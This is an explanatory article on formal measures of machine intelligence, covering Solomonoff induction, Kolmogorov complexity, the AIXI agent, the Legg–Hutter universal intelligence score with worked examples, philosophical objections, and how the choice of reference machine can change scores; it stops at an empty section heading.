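# Formal measures of machine intelligence based on Solomonoff induction and AIXI

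## Agents, environments and the simplicity prior

A formal measure of machine intelligence is a mathematical rule that assigns a number to an agent, so that we can compare agents built in very different ways. One family of these measures scores an agent by its expected reward across every environment that a computer program could simulate, giving more weight to those that short programs describe. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published the best-known of these measures in 2007. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) traces the measure to two earlier ideas. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff found a general method for predicting binary sequences. In the late 1990s, Hutter combined that method with decision theory to define AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the 2007 measure. No computer can run AIXI or Solomonoff's method, but the definitions are exact and fairly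 short.

### The interaction loop

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. At each discrete time step $t$, the agent outputs an action $a_t$, and the environment then returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and outgoing data packets, its observations are the readings of cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal. Rewards may be rare. For a chess player, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) suggests +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

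The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that maps each possible history to the next action, or to a probability for each action. In this theory, an agent is its policy, so two machines that would act alike after every history count as the same agent, whatever their internal workings. An environment is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next observation and reward, based on the history and the agent's latest action.

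Under these definitions, a lever pulled at step 3 may matter at step 3,000, and some actions may lead into traps that no later action can escape. Most research on reinforcement learning rules out the first possibility by working with Markov decision processes, environments in which the latest observation contains everything relevant to the future. The general theory drops that restriction but still assumes that the agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through inputs and outputs. Leike calls this the dualistic model, and researchers in AI safety call such an agent a Cartesian agent. The model fits a chess program well but fits a robot rather badly, because the robot's hardware is part of the world.

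### Adding up reward

An agent that never stops may collect an infinite total. A policy that earns 1 at every step and a policy that earns 1 at every second step then have the same total, infinity, although the first is plainly better. The usual remedy is a discount function, a list of non-negative weights $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \ldots$ with a finite sum $\Gamma$. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the weighted total is finite, and dividing it by $\Gamma$ gives a number between 0 and 1. That number is the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$:

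$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t\, r_t\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all histories that the policy and the environment could produce together, each weighted by its probability.

Geometric discounting, the most common choice, sets $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for a constant $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that earns a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1, and a policy that earns 1 at odd steps only has a value of about 0.53. The steps after the first 44 carry less than one per cent of the total weight. The same holds counting from any later step, so the agent always looks about equally far ahead. With $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$, the agent looks further ahead as it ages. At step 1,000, roughly half of the remaining weight lies in the next thousand steps. Setting all weights to zero after some step $m$ gives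 the agent a finite lifetime.

There is no mathematical reason to prefer any one of these choices, and each reflects a preference about how much the distant future counts. Bounding the rewards is a milder assumption. Leike points out that stretching or shifting a bounded reward scale leaves the best policy unchanged, provided the environment's probabilities add up to 1. If rewards are unbounded, even their discounted sum can diverge. Leike also assumes that the agent has finitely many actions, and the environment finitely many responses, at each step. Under these conditions every environment has at least one optimal policy.

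### Program length and Kolmogorov complexity

Giving simple environments more weight requires a definition of "simple", which comes from computer science. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory. A universal Turing machine can imitate any Turing machine $T$ by running a program that makes it give the same output as $T$ on every input. Measuring the length of programs requires choosing one universal machine $U$, called the reference machine.

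Programs here are prefix-free strings of bits, meaning that no program is the beginning of a longer one. The machine can therefore tell where a program ends without an end marker. Prefix-freeness also turns lengths into something like probabilities. If a fair coin supplies the bits, a given program of length $\ell$ comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. A sequence of tosses can begin with at most one program, so the probabilities of all programs add up to at most 1.

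The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then halts:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because short programs are scarce. Fewer than one string in $2^k$ can have a program more than $k$ bits shorter than the string. The same definition covers anything that can be written in bits, including the rule of an environment.

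$K$ depends on the reference machine, since a task that takes ten bits on one machine may take ten thousand on another. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal machines $A$ and $B$ there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le c \quad\text{for every string } x$$

The proof uses an interpreter, a program $q$ for machine $A$ that runs programs written for $B$. If $p$ is the shortest program for $x$ on $B$, then $q$ followed by $p$ prints $x$ on $A$, so $K_A(x)$ is at most $K_B(x) + |q|$. An interpreter on $B$ for programs written for $A$ gives the other half of the inequality.

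The constant can be large, as a simple example shows. Let $A$ be any machine and $s$ a string of a thousand random bits. A second machine, $B$, prints $s$ when its program is the single bit 1. When a program starts with 0, $B$ drops the 0 and runs the rest exactly as $A$ would, so the interpreter for $A$ on $B$ is one bit long. The string $s$ has complexity 1 on $B$ and, almost certainly, about a thousand on $A$, while every other string's complexity is exactly one bit higher on $B$ than on $A$. An interpreter for $B$ written on $A$ has to contain $s$, so it takes about a thousand bits. That difference is negligible for objects whose shortest programs run to billions of bits, but it can account for all of a short string's complexity, and choosing a longer $s$ can make it arbitrarily large.

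### Prediction from random programs

Solomonoff's idea was to feed the reference machine with coin tosses and ask what it is likely to print. For this purpose the machine is of a slightly different type, called monotone: it reads its program bit by bit, never erases what it has printed, and may go on printing for ever. The Solomonoff prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$:

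$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

The sum counts each program once, at the bit where $x$ is first complete. A 20-bit program adds about one millionth to the total, and a 30-bit program about one billionth. Short explanations therefore count most, in the spirit of Ockham's razor. Every program that fits the data still adds something, which Leike connects with Epicurus' advice to keep every explanation consistent with the facts. One can also start from hypotheses instead of random bits, by listing every probability rule that a program can approximate from below, weighting each rule by 2 to the power of minus its complexity, and adding up the weighted rules. Leike credits Wood and colleagues with proving in 2011 that the two methods are equivalent.

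Some programs print $x$ and then print nothing more, so the probabilities of all the continuations of $x$ can add up to less than the probability of $x$. A function with such a shortfall is a semimeasure. Leike and Hutter (2015) suggest in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the missing probability can be read as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies, although they use semimeasures mainly as a technical device.

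Prediction with $M$ is simple to state. Given the bits so far, compare the probability that $M$ assigns to the string with a 0 added and to the string with a 1 added, and guess the likelier bit. Suppose that the true sequence is deterministic and that some program $p$ prints it. The number of wrong guesses, over the whole infinite sequence, is then at most $|p|$. Leike's argument takes only a few lines:

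1. Before any data arrive, the probability that $M$ assigns to the true sequence so far is at most 1.
2. A wrong guess means that the true bit had a conditional probability of one half or less, so each wrong guess at least halves that probability.
3. The program $p$ prints the true sequence and adds at least $2^{-|p|}$ to it at every stage, so the probability can never fall below $2^{-|p|}$.
4. A quantity that starts at 1 or less and never falls below $2^{-|p|}$ can halve at most $|p|$ times.

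If a 1,000-bit program prints the binary digits of π, Solomonoff's method, starting with no knowledge of π, makes at most 1,000 mistakes in predicting them. Such bounds often appear as a constant multiple of the complexity because they come from a more general theorem about random sources, which compares Solomonoff's method with a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The expected number of extra errors Solomonoff's method makes grows no faster than the square root of the informed predictor's expected errors, plus a term proportional to the complexity of the source.

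The result is strong, and it holds on any reference machine because, by the invariance theorem, changing the machine adds only a constant number of errors. But the bound doesn't limit when the errors occur. Leike and Hutter note that on a reference machine whose shortest program is longer than $m$ bits, there is no guarantee of fewer than $m$ errors, so the first $m$ guesses could all be wrong. Confidence also builds slowly. Leike shows that the probability of the correct next bit approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function. The hypothesis that a pattern holds until step $t$ and then breaks needs only as many extra bits as it takes to describe $t$. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, and when $t is one of them, the hypothesis keeps a noticeable share of the probability until step $t$, however long the pattern has held.

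### AIXI

Solomonoff's predictor has no influence on what it predicts. Legg compares it to someone forecasting the movements of the planets, or the stock market as seen by an investor too small to move prices. A chess player is in a different position, because each move changes what comes next. Hutter's extension handles this by letting each hypothesis take the agent's actions as input. Write $e_t$ for the observation and reward at step $t$ together. The universal mixture $\xi$ then assigns to a series of observations and rewards, given a series of actions, the probability

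$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

where $\nu$ runs over all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. That class contains every computable environment. Hutter uses it, semimeasures included, because a program can list all its members and because the mixture itself then belongs to it.

AIXI is the policy with the highest value in the mixture $\xi$. An agent's Legg–Hutter score is essentially its value in $\xi$, so AIXI has the highest score by definition. More than one policy counts as AIXI, because ties between actions of equal value can be broken in different ways and because $\xi$ depends on the choice of reference machine. No invariance theorem limits how much that choice affects AIXI.

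Suppose only two environments are possible, each with a left and a right button. In the first, which takes 10 bits to describe, the left button always gives a reward of 1 and the right button 0. In the second, which takes 12 bits, the rewards are swapped. The weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-12}$, a ratio of four to one, so AIXI gives the first environment a probability of 0.8 and presses left. If the reward is 0, AIXI rules out the first environment and presses right from then on. If the rewards were partly random, a single reward of 0 would only lower the first environment's weight. The full AIXI agent does the same with infinitely many environments.

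In its simplest version, with a lifetime of $m$ steps and no discounting, Hutter writes the whole agent as one formula for the action at step $k$:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum takes every program $q$ that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, outputs exactly this series of observations and rewards, and adds up $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$. All the learning happens in this step, because it excludes programs that contradict the history. The bracket is the reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima then work back from the end of the agent's life to the present, averaging over what the environment might return and choosing the best action at each step. This is similar to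 how a chess program searches ahead, but with averages in place of an opponent's best replies. Even if the last sum were known, the search would be infeasible in practice. With two actions and four possible responses per step, looking ten steps ahead involves more than a billion futures.

Success in prediction carries over only partly to action. Leike proves that in any environment in the class, the agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value. No such result holds for actions the agent never takes. AIXI can therefore predict accurately and still settle on a poor policy, because it may never try the action that would correct its estimate.

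No program can compute any of this exactly, for a reason that already applies to $M$. If a program could compute $M$, a second program could use it to print, at each step, whichever bit $M$ makes less likely. The probability of the resulting sequence under $M$ would at least halve at every step and so shrink towards zero. But the second program has some fixed length $c$, so the probability of its output can never fall below $2^{-c}$. This contradiction shows that no program can compute $M$. A computer can still approximate $M(x)$ by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-|p|}$ each time another program $p$ prints $x$. The running total rises towards $M(x)$, but one can never tell how far it still has to go, because no general method decides whether a program that has stopped printing will ever print again.

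Accounts of how far AIXI is from being computable have changed. Hutter described it in 2012 as limit-computable, meaning that a program could produce a series of guesses at the next action that eventually settles on the right one, without any signal that it has settled. Leike disputes this because, when two actions have exactly the same value, the running estimates of their values may keep overtaking each other forever, so that the guess never settles. Leike's thesis states that AIXI is not limit-computable, but its table of results lists a weaker result, that on one particular reference machine finding AIXI's actions is at least as hard as deciding whether programs halt. Leike also proves that an agent is limit-computable if it accepts any action within a fixed small margin of the best one, which avoids the problem with ties.

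## The Legg–Hutter measure, part by part

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) surveyed psychologists' definitions of intelligence, took ten that they thought shared a perspective, and condensed them into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned this definition into the formula that defines the measure.

The ten definitions vary in wording. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, wrote of judgement and of adapting to circumstances, W. V. Bingham of solving new problems, and Robert Sternberg of the skill of achieving whatever one wants in life. They all involve a person dealing with something outside themselves that they don't fully know beforehand and can succeed or fail at. Other definitions list particular capacities. A statement signed by 52 experts includes reasoning, planning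 and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter treat such capacities as causes of success, and define intelligence by the success itself, whatever its cause.

Legg and Hutter picked the ten because they were similar, so the agreement among them is only weak evidence that psychologists in general agree. It does show that the sentence expresses a common view. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), Legg and Hutter claimed little more than that, and they expected some researchers to object.

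The idea went through several versions. In Legg and Hutter's two-page conference paper, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), the sentence had "general ability" in place of "ability". Their longer 2006 paper dropped "general" and gave the formula in its present form. Their short abstract, *A Formal Definition of Intelligence for Artificial Systems*, has the same formula but keeps "general", so the word made no difference to the mathematics. The 2007 paper kept the formula and added a survey of rival tests, replies to critics, and a planning agent in the ranking of agents. It also made one technical change, defining the complexity of an environment as the complexity of its number in a list of all environments, instead of the length of the shortest program that computes it.

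The formula gives an agent $\pi$ the score

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

| Words of the definition | Part of the formula |
|---|---|
| "an agent" | $\pi$, the agent's policy |
| "ability to achieve goals" | $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$, the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$ |
| "a wide range of environments" | $E$, the set of environments, and the sum over it |
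| no counterpart | $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the weight of each environment |

The measure has no separate symbol for the goal because each environment determines what earns a reward. Legg and Hutter also considered building the goal into the agent, which would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words, which would require the agent to understand language better than a dog can. Rewards work for both dogs and programs. However, as in animal testing, a poor result may mean either that the agent couldn't do the task or that it never found out what the task was.

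### Reward without a discount rate

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins in each round and the agent guesses how many will show heads. A right guess earns a reward of 1. If the coins are fair, "one" is right half the time, and "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time. Always guessing "one" is the best policy, but every policy's total reward is infinite without discounting.

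Discounting requires a choice of rate, and that choice can decide which agent is better. Suppose one agent earns a reward of 0.9 per step from the start, while another explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 per step. After 100 steps the first agent is ahead by 90 to 36. The second draws level at step 640 and is ahead from then on. Any fixed geometric rate also limits how far ahead an agent looks, and some tasks require it to look beyond that limit. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition of intelligence, without the discount rate as a free parameter.

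Their solution was to restrict the environments instead. An environment enters the sum only if the total reward it pays out can never exceed 1. The value is then a plain expected total:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right]\le 1$$

The coin game qualifies if a right guess in round $k$ pays $2^{-k}$. Always guessing "one" then has a value of 1/2, and guessing at random has a value of 1/3.

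Legg argues in his thesis that nothing is lost this way. The figure of 1 only sets the scale, and since $E$ contains every environment with a bounded total, it contains every possible way of spreading rewards over time. That is true, but the different ways don't count equally. A game whose prizes halve each round has a short program, while one whose prizes follow an irregular timetable needs a long one and gets a lower weight. The simplicity weights now determine how much the future matters.

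The forum post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* objects that a cap on total future reward doesn't reflect reality. Legg and Hutter had already replied to a similar complaint. They agreed that it would be odd to expect the universe to respect such a cap, but said that the universe doesn't contain rewards for particular agents either. Reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, as pain is when someone touches something hot. A more accurate model would have a third component, a goal system that reads the state of the environment and issues rewards, and the cap would apply to that system. Legg and Hutter included it in the environment for convenience. Putting it under the agent's control would have made the framework meaningless, since the perfect agent could give itself the maximum reward all the time, which they compared to taking drugs.

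### The set of environments

Legg and Hutter include only environments for which a program can compute the probabilities of observations and rewards. Including every rule that assigns such probabilities would give a wider range, but there are uncountably many of these rules. Most have no finite description, so no computer could run them as tests, and they would contain little structure for an agent to learn. The computable environments are still infinite in number and unlimited in complexity, and they can involve chance. For example, a very short program can assign each side of a coin a probability of one half, although no program can print a typical infinite series of tosses.

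The physical universe may not be computable in this sense. Legg and Hutter reply that all known laws of physics are computable, including those of quantum theory and chaotic systems, even if they are slow to simulate. They add that an agent successful across computable worlds would probably also do well in a world that a computable model closely approximates.

### Why simple environments count for more

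The informal definition doesn't include simplicity, so the weights need a separate justification. Legg and Hutter first note that the weights can't all be equal, because equal weights on infinitely many environments would add up to infinity or zero. This is correct, but it only requires the weights to have a finite sum. A rule that gave one very complex environment half of the total weight could meet that requirement.

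Their second argument is about what an intelligent agent does when several hypotheses fit its observations. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also produces these four numbers, but gives 58 next. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, and so reward Ockham's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter conclude that a measure of intelligence should reward this preference too, at least on average. If simple environments have more weight, an agent that favors simple explanations will earn more reward on average.

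Halving the weight with each extra bit is a further choice, which Legg and Hutter call the natural one because each bit of a program has two possible values. Weights of $3^{-K}$ would also have a finite sum, and would favour simple environments even more strongly.

The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. An environment with intricate structure is complex, but it is easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg suggests there may be some merit in weighting each environment by the complexity of its simplest good solution instead. He keeps the original rule because Ockham's razor assigns probabilities to models of the world, not to strategies for doing well in it.

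### A worked example

Suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 3, 5 and 8 bits on some reference machine. In each environment, the agent chooses between action 0 and action 1 at every step, and the available rewards add up to 1. Action 1 is always right in the 3-bit environment. The right action follows a simple pattern in the 5-bit environment and a more intricate one in the 8-bit environment. In each of these two, half of the reward is available on steps where action 1 is right.

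| Agent | 3 bits (weight 0.125) | 5 bits (weight 0.03125) | 8 bits (weight 0.0039) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes action 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1426 |
| Learner | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1441 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0801 |

The first score is $0.125\times 1+0.03125\times 0.5+0.00390625\times 0.5$, and the other two are calculated the same way. The learner loses a tenth of the reward in every environment while it finds out which pattern applies.

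The learner scores only about one per cent higher than the rigid agent, which never learns, because the 3-bit environment carries 78 per cent of the total weight and the rigid agent performs perfectly there. If the learner's value in that environment fell from 0.9 to 0.88, its score would drop to 0.1416, below the rigid agent's. An agent that earned the maximum value in the two harder environments and nothing in the simplest would score 0.0352, less than half the random agent's score.

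The full set of environments has the same kind of imbalance. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes a different way of comparing agents, lists this as a defect. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in those of 100 bits or less almost completely determines the score. Because the weights have a finite sum, every reference machine has such a threshold, but its value depends on the machine.

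Complex environments can still matter as a group. For each password of $n$ bits, there is an environment that shows the agent the password and rewards it for typing the password back. Describing one of these environments takes at most about $n+2\log_2 n$ bits plus a constant, because the program has to contain the password and mark where it ends. There are $2^n$ passwords, so the group's total weight shrinks no faster than $1/n^2$. With $n=1{,}000$ this is about a millionth, times a constant factor, whereas the environment for a single random password could weigh less than $10^{-300}$. An agent that can copy what it sees succeeds in all of them, so general skills of this sort raise the score far more than mastery of any one complex task.

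### The score as value in the mixture

The sum over environments equals the agent's value in a single environment, the universal mixture $\xi$. Legg and Hutter stated this identity in 2006 and attributed it to the linearity of $V$. To spell it out, let $h$ be a history of $k$ steps that ends with the reward $r_k$. Write $\pi(h)$ for the product of the probabilities that the agent gives to its actions in $h$, and $\mu(h)$ for the product of those that the environment gives to its responses. Then

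$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}=\sum_{k}\sum_{h} r_k\,\pi(h)\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(h)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\sum_{k}\sum_{h} r_k\,\pi(h)\,\mu(h)=\Upsilon(\pi)$$

The first step writes out the mixture's probability for $h$, and the second changes the order of the sums, which is valid because no term is negative.

In the example with three environments, an agent's score equals its expected reward from a lottery. The lottery puts the agent in the 3-bit environment with probability 0.125, in the 5-bit one with probability 0.03125 and in the 8-bit one with probability 0.0039. Otherwise the agent gets nothing. The agent is not told the result of the draw. The learner's expected reward is 0.1441.

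AIXI maximises value in the mixture, so it has the highest possible score, but this argument has two technical gaps. First, the mixture in the identity covers only the computable environments with bounded total reward, a narrower class than the one in Hutter's definition, so the top agent is strictly a version of AIXI for that class. Second, without discounting there may be no best policy. For example, suppose a button works only once, and pressing it at step $t$ gives a reward of 1 with probability $1-1/t$. Waiting one more step always improves the odds, but an agent that waits for ever gets nothing, so agents can approach the highest value without reaching it. Legg and Hutter write the upper limit of the score as a maximum that AIXI attains, and don't discuss this case.

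Even without these gaps, AIXI's top score would not be evidence that the score measures intelligence. Hutter had earlier defined an ordering of agents with AIXI at the top, and Legg says that this approach makes AIXI the best "by construction". He writes that anyone who calls such an ordering a definition of intelligence has to show how it relates to what people mean by the word. The derivation therefore starts from psychologists' definitions of intelligence, and the case for the measure depends on those definitions and on the steps from them to the formula.

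AIXI's top score also does not mean that it does best in every environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty \$10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. "Yes" wins the note and "no" loses it. After a dozen rounds any sensible player says yes every time, but the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. The sensible player still scores higher on the measure because it averages over all environments, giving simpler ones more weight, and environments in which such a pattern continues are simpler than those in which it suddenly becomes deadly.

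Theorems about how AIXI behaves would be better evidence that a high score means something. Legg and Hutter cite a proof that AIXI's performance converges to the best possible in any environment where a general agent can achieve this. The result in Legg's thesis is limited to a universal agent whose mixture contains only environments of a suitable class, such as Markov decision processes in which the agent can always return to earlier states. Legg also notes that such convergence does not show how soon an agent performs well. For predicting a deterministic sequence, the best bound known in 2008 for the universal agent was exponentially worse than the one for Solomonoff's predictor.

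### Ranking types of agent

Nobody can calculate a real agent's score exactly, because $K$ is uncomputable. But we can sometimes argue that one agent must score higher than another, as Legg and Hutter do for a series of simple designs.

Legg and Hutter rank a random agent lowest, apart from agents that try to fail. Its score is above zero because some environments give reward whatever the agent does. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores very low. Its value in the chess environment is high, but if the shortest description of that environment took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most about $10^{-301}$ to the score, and Deep Blue can exploit hardly anything outside chess. *Measuring the intelligence of a machine* (Fievet, 2005) quotes Legg and Hutter as saying that Deep Blue also scores very low on the first version of the measure. They consider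 the low score correct because they see intelligence as a strong ability to adapt.

Legg and Hutter rank a basic learner above Deep Blue. The learner keeps a table of the average reward that has followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the best average 90 per cent of the time and a random action otherwise. It is poorly suited to an environment that gives no observations and gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one. The best policy there is to alternate, but the basic learner's table doesn't include its own last action. A second learner, whose table covers the last two actions, observations and rewards, can learn to alternate, so Legg and Hutter rank it higher.

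Both learners consider only the next reward, which is a handicap in an environment called the slide. At step $k$, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of $2^{-k-4}$ or climb for no reward. If it climbs, it slides down at the next step whatever it does and receives the full reward of $2^{-(k+1)}$. An agent that always rests collects 1/16 in total, and one that climbs at every opportunity collects 1/3. The two learners mostly rest. A third learner, which chooses the action with the best estimated total over the next two rewards, learns to climb and ranks above them. Agents with longer memories that plan further ahead rank higher still, with AIXI at the top.

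The order is plausible, but Legg and Hutter argue for it informally. They say that the basic learner does better than the random agent in "almost all" environments, but the alternating environment casts some doubt on this. As long as the basic learner sticks to one favourite action, it changes actions on only about one step in ten, whereas the random agent changes on about half of its steps and earns more. A learner with a longer memory will, as they say, adapt to every regularity that one with a shorter memory can, but it has more table entries to fill first, and the reward it misses in the meantime lowers its score. They add that for more sophisticated agents it is usually difficult to prove which of two scores higher.

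Legg and Hutter don't place humans in their ordering of agents. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, which may be little help in an arbitrary computable environment. Legg and Hutter think humans might score no better than some learning algorithms, and say that only experiments could settle the question.

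### Objections to a purely behavioural measure

Early reactions were often general. Legg told Fievet that some people believed no formula could define intelligence. By 2007 he and Hutter had reported that one of them followed such a sceptic out of a conference centre and down the street, asking for an explanation but not getting one. Others thought the formula was obviously right and already well known. Legg and Hutter accept that it follows fairly directly from reinforcement learning and Ockham's razor for anyone who accepts both, but say that no one had combined them this way before or argued that the result deserves to be called intelligence.

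Most of the philosophical objections are about the score depending only on what the agent does. Ned Block described a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter answer that they don't care how the agent works. If it succeeds in a huge range of environments, it has the ability they set out to define. A lookup table would be very inefficient but no less capable.

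A finite lookup table can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. AIXI's expected rewards over all steps have a finite sum, so for some large enough $m$, nearly all of its score comes from the first $m$ steps. Only finitely many histories of that length are possible, and a table can list AIXI's action after each of them. With four possible responses from the environment at each step, a table for 50 steps would need about $10^{30}$ entries, so no one will ever build one. But anyone who thinks that a table can't be intelligent has to conclude that a score almost as high as AIXI's doesn't guarantee intelligence.

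John Searle's objection is similar. He imagines a person in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding measurably affects performance in some well-defined situation, their measure already reflects that effect, because it covers all such situations. If understanding makes no measurable difference, they consider it irrelevant to their aim of building powerful and flexible machines. They say the same of consciousness, emotion and free will, without denying that these exist. Their answer is consistent, but it narrows the question to what a machine can achieve, and Block and Searle were asking about something else.

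Other critics would include efficiency in the measure. Ray Kurzweil and Pei Wang, for instance, define intelligence partly by how well a system copes with limited time, knowledge or resources. Legg and Hutter reply that people don't usually judge intelligence this way, and that no one would consider a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They consider intelligence per unit of computation an important goal for AI research, but a separate quantity. The score does include one kind of efficiency, since an agent that needs less experience to learn an environment usually collects more reward there.

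Bruce Edmonds argued that universal intelligence is impossible because of David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem, under which all methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Legg and Hutter point out that their weights are unequal, so the theorem doesn't apply. They leave open whether a related result might limit the scores of computable agents, and speculate that if feasible machines had such a limit and humans exceeded it, human thought would have to contain something uncomputable. Computability alone can't set a limit below AIXI's score, because a program can store any finite table, which lets computable agents come as close to that score as one likes. A lower limit for real machines would have to come from their size or speed.

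## How the choice of reference machine changes the score

The complexity of an environment, and so its weight in the Legg–Hutter score, depends on the reference machine. In the earlier example with three environments of 3, 5 and 8 bits, the learner narrowly beat the rigid agent that always takes action 1. Another machine could have a 2-bit program for the simplest environment and programs of the same length as before for the other two.

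| Agent | Score with the simplest environment at 3 bits | Score with it at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes action 1 | 0.1426 | 0.2676 |
| Learner | 0.1441 | 0.2566 |
| Random | 0.0801 | 0.1426 |

The rigid agent is now ahead. The learner scores 0.1 lower than the rigid agent in the simplest environment and 0.4 higher in each of the other two, so it leads only when the simplest environment weighs less than four times as much as the other two together. The simplest environment weighs 3.6 times as much as the others when it takes 3 bits to describe, and 7.1 times as much when it takes 2.

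### Why the constant matters more for an agent than for a predictor

For a predictor, the constant in the invariance theorem adds only a fixed number of errors, because the predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed and can correct itself. An agent has no such guarantee. Its first action may lead into a trap, so a prior that misleads it for one step can make it lose all later reward. It may also never try the action that would correct its prior.

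Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts future reward has to start collecting reward early, when it knows little beyond its prior, and the prior's bias can last for the agent's whole life.

The invariance theorem does limit how much scores can change, but only loosely. Suppose that machines $A$ and $B$ can each run the other's programs with an interpreter of $c$ bits. The weight of each environment then differs between the machines by a factor of at most $2^c$, and the same holds for each agent's score:

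$$2^{-c}\,\Upsilon_A(\pi)\;\le\;\Upsilon_B(\pi)\;\le\;2^{c}\,\Upsilon_A(\pi)$$

This guarantees the order of two agents only if one scores more than $2^{2c}$ times as much as the other on machine $A$. Even with 10-bit interpreters, that factor is about a million. In the three-environment example, an agent that earned every available reward would score only twice as much as the random agent.

### A machine for any favourite environment

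Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that a suitable machine can make any single environment dominate the score. Choose an environment $\mu$ and a number $n$, and build a machine with these rules:

- The one-bit program 1 computes $\mu$.
- A program that starts with $n+1$ zeros drops them and runs the rest as the old machine would.
- Every other program runs for ever without producing anything.

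The environment $\mu$ now has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together weigh at most $2^{-(n+1)}$. An agent's score is therefore half its value in $\mu$ plus a tiny remainder. With $n=9$ the remainder is below one thousandth, although the interpreter for the old machine is only ten bits long. If $\mu$ is chess, Deep Blue's score rises from negligible to near 1/2, and no agent can score much higher.

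Hibbard also used this construction against AIXI. For any number of steps, a finite table of AIXI's actions defines an environment that gives AIXI no reward during those steps and gives some other agent the full reward. If most of the discount weight falls within those steps, the other agent scores higher than AIXI under a reference machine that gives this environment enough weight. This does not contradict AIXI's top score, because this AIXI still plans with the old machine rather than the one used for scoring.

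### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter (2015) went further and changed the machine inside AIXI itself. Their first construction, the indifference prior, makes every action look equally good to an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. Each program on the new machine $U'$ begins with a string $s$ of $m$ bits, followed by an ordinary program $p$ for the old machine $U$:

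$$U'(s\,p,\;a_{1:m}) = U(p,\;a_{1:m}\ \text{xor}\ s)$$

The operation xor flips the actions where $s$ has a 1 and leaves the others unchanged, so the program $p$ receives a scrambled version of the agent's actions.

For every program that rewards action 0 at some step, there is now an equally long one that rewards action 1 at that step. Since all $2^m$ strings $s$ have the same length, they have equal weight, and the action that reaches $p$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the agent chooses. Experience doesn't help, because although a reward at step 1 may reveal the first bit of $s$, the second bit is independent of the first. Every policy is therefore optimal in this mixture, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

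If a measure used the same machine, all agents with that lifetime would get the same score. A similar result holds for agents without a finite lifetime. With a geometric discount factor of 0.9 and a machine built for $m=44$, the scores of any two agents differ by at most 0.01, because later steps have little weight.

Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural, since it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer. It also has to match the agent's lifetime, and the proof fails for an agent that lives longer than $m$ steps.

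### The dogmatic prior

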